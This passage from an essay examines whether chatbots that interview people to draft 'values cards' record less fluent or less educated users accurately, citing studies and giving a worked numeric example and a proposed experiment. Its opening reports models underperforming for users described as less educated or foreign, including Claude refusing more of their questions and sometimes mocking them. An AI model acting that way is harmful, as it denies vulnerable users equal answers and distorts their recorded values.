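A chatbot may also treat people differently depending on how they write or who they appear to be. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3, which newer models have since replaced, on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of an imaginary user. On a test about common misconceptions, all three were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native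 English speaker than with no biography.

Claude also refused to answer nearly 11 per cent of questions from users described as less educated and foreign, compared with 3.61 per cent when it was given no biography. Some of its refusals mocked the user's supposed way of speaking. The questions were the same for everyone, so the models were responding to the biographies. An AI interviewer with this flaw might ask a poorly educated person simpler questions, or accept a cruder account of that person's values. But the researchers had used a model to write many of the biographies, and some were close to caricature, which may have exaggerated the effect.

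Later studies changed the wording instead. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases*, researchers took exam questions that models could answer in standard American English and put them into other dialects:

- On one test, accuracy fell by 5 to 16 percentage points for Singaporean and African American English.
- On another, it fell by 7 to 20 points.

Some of the models in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) were small. The questions kept their meaning across dialects, so a person who knew both would have had no reason to answer differently.

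The language of the conversation also matters. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models gave worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. Another model rated the answers and might have been biased against Hindi, so the researchers translated some answers to check. Answers translated from English into Hindi scored better than answers translated from Hindi into English, so the Hindi originals do seem to have been worse.

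Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) report the finding most directly relevant to values cards in *Lost in Translation*. They turned real requests for writing help into 190,911 versions that varied in the fluency of their English, and gave them to 34 models. The models mirrored the vocabulary and rhetorical quality of the requests, but not their spelling mistakes. The least fluent requests got substantially worse answers than the most fluent ones.

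If drafts of values cards follow the same pattern, a less fluent person will get a correctly spelled card with little depth. It may lose to a richer card when other people compare them, even if the value behind it is just as good. That would weaken the hope that having a model draft the cards puts everyone on an equal footing. But interviews differ from writing requests, and a chatbot that asks good follow-up questions might get enough from a halting speaker to write a good card.

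### How a record can reverse the majority

An invented example shows how much unequal recording could matter. Suppose a town uses a chatbot to find out whether its residents put family loyalty or self-expression first. Of 50 fluent residents, 15 choose family loyalty and 35 choose self-expression. Of 50 less fluent residents, 40 choose family loyalty and 10 choose self-expression. Across both groups, family loyalty wins by 55 to 45.

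The chatbot manages to record the value of 90 per cent of the fluent residents but only 40 per cent of the others. On average, the town gets these results:

| | Family loyalty | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent residents, true number | 15 | 35 |
| Less fluent residents, true number | 40 | 10 |
| **Everyone, true number** | **55** | **45** |
| Fluent residents, recorded | 13.5 | 31.5 |
| Less fluent residents, recorded | 16 | 4 |
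| **Everyone, recorded** | **29.5** | **35.5** |

Self-expression now appears to win because more than twice as many fluent people as less fluent ones have answered the chatbot, even though it has interpreted every answer correctly.

The town could correct this by giving the two groups equal weight. Of the residents on record, 30 per cent of the fluent and 80 per cent of the less fluent chose family loyalty. The average of the two is 55 per cent, the true figure.

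This works only if, within each group, people's silence is unrelated to the value they hold. Suppose that some of the less fluent residents who put family first also think it improper to discuss their families with a machine. The chatbot records answers from 12 of the 40 less fluent residents who put family first and 8 of the 10 who prefer self-expression. It still has answers from 20 of the 50, or 40 per cent, but only 60 per cent of those 20 chose family loyalty. Weighting the groups equally then puts family loyalty at 45 per cent, so self-expression again wrongly comes out ahead.

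The town could not tell from the record which case it was in, because it would have heard from the same share of people in both. Someone would have to visit a sample of the silent residents and find out what they value in another way, for example with pictures or a short list of portraits.

Recording everybody would not be enough either. Suppose all 100 residents get a card, but the chatbot reads too much autonomy into what people type, as the model did in *AI and My Values*. If it gives a self-expression card to 8 of the 40 less fluent residents who put family first, and they approve it, the count becomes 47 for family and 53 for self-expression, which gets the majority wrong. Weighting cannot correct this error, because every resident has received and approved a card.

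### A direct test of fluency bias

The research on dialects and second languages measured how well models answer questions and write texts. To test whether chatbots record values less accurately for less fluent people, researchers would have to have the same people complete both a chat and a recognition task, then compare the results across levels of verbal ability.

Researchers would need participants with a wide range of schooling, including people who speak the chatbot's language as a second language. They would measure fluency with a separate vocabulary and speaking test rather than infer it from the interview. Each participant would have a chatbot interview that ended in a card and, some weeks apart, would rate a set of portraits. Half would start with the interview and half with the portraits.

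Suppose the card matches the person's favourite portrait for 80 per cent of the most fluent participants but only 50 per cent of the least fluent. The gap could come from a fluency bias in the chat or from errors in the portrait task, so the researchers should ask participants to choose a portrait again. If the most fluent choose the same favourite 90 per cent of the time and the least fluent 60 per cent, the cards fall ten points short of the repeat rate in both groups, and the portrait task would explain most of the difference. If the least fluent instead repeat their choice 85 per cent of the time, their cards fall 35 points short, and the chat is the more likely cause.

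The same experiment could test whether a model's drafting helps. A random half of participants would write their own cards and the other half would approve a draft. If drafting helps the inarticulate, the least fluent people should benefit most. Decoy cards would show whether they benefited from accurate drafts or only seemed to benefit because they approved whatever they saw.

A card and a portrait can also agree because the person liked the same fine-sounding words in both. The researchers should ask a relative or close friend of at least some participants what the participant would be ashamed to stop caring about. The answers would also help separate strong evaluation from lasting preference, which neither a match with a portrait nor a participant's satisfaction can do.

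### Voice, concrete choices and conduct

People who type badly may still speak well. A farmer might tell a long story about a horse sale while mending a fence, but type only two lines about it. Talking to a chatbot would spare him the spelling, but the software must first recognise his words. In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested five companies' speech recognition systems, which on average got about 35 of every 100 words wrong for Black American speakers and 19 for white ones. Those systems are old, but any similar error today would distort a person's answer before the model began to interpret it.

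A recording also contains pauses and changes of tone, and a system may guess at what they mean. Yun and colleagues imagine a system that notices a long delay after a question about religion and concludes that the subject is sensitive for the person. But the person may have been translating in his head, or have thought the question rude. A voice is harder to make anonymous than a typed message, and a microphone at home picks up people who never agreed to take part.

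People need fewer words to respond to concrete choices. A chatbot could describe a sale, such as selling the sick ewe to a stranger, and let the farmer answer yes or no. It could pick each new case to rule out an explanation his earlier answers left open, which a printed questionnaire cannot do. Belinda Li and colleagues tried something similar in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), where models asked people questions or presented difficult cases. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves, and people felt the process took less effort.

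A chatbot would still need a number of cases to learn much, and people may be wrong about what they would do. Their answers can also be sensitive, since an employer or a dishonest dealer could use a list of the situations in which someone would keep quiet about a fault, or the price at which they would give in. But people know what they have told the chatbot, and they can refuse to answer.

People have much less control over a system that watches what they do than over one that asks them questions. Records of purchases, journeys and messages require no words, which makes them appealing for people who cannot explain themselves, but a system that only watches cannot ask people why they did something. Yun and colleagues imagine a household robot that notices a father playing golf at weekends instead of staying with his family. The robot might conclude that he cares little about them, when he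 is in fact playing with a client whose business pays the rent.

Watching people to learn their values also reveals much else about them, and about others who never agreed to be watched. Even in the casual chats with Day, one participant discussed her mother's politics and another his roommate's habits. A third said afterwards that Day had seemed like a person, but in the background "Day was taking notes." Seventeen of the twenty participants worried about companies using such technology to build profiles of people's values.

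Yun and colleagues recommend that people be able to see, limit and withdraw what a system has inferred about them. This right does little for inarticulate people if using it means typing an explanation, because someone who could not say what he valued will also struggle to say why a profile of him is wrong. He needs a simpler way to reject it, such as pointing to the wrong part or asking someone who knows him well to help.
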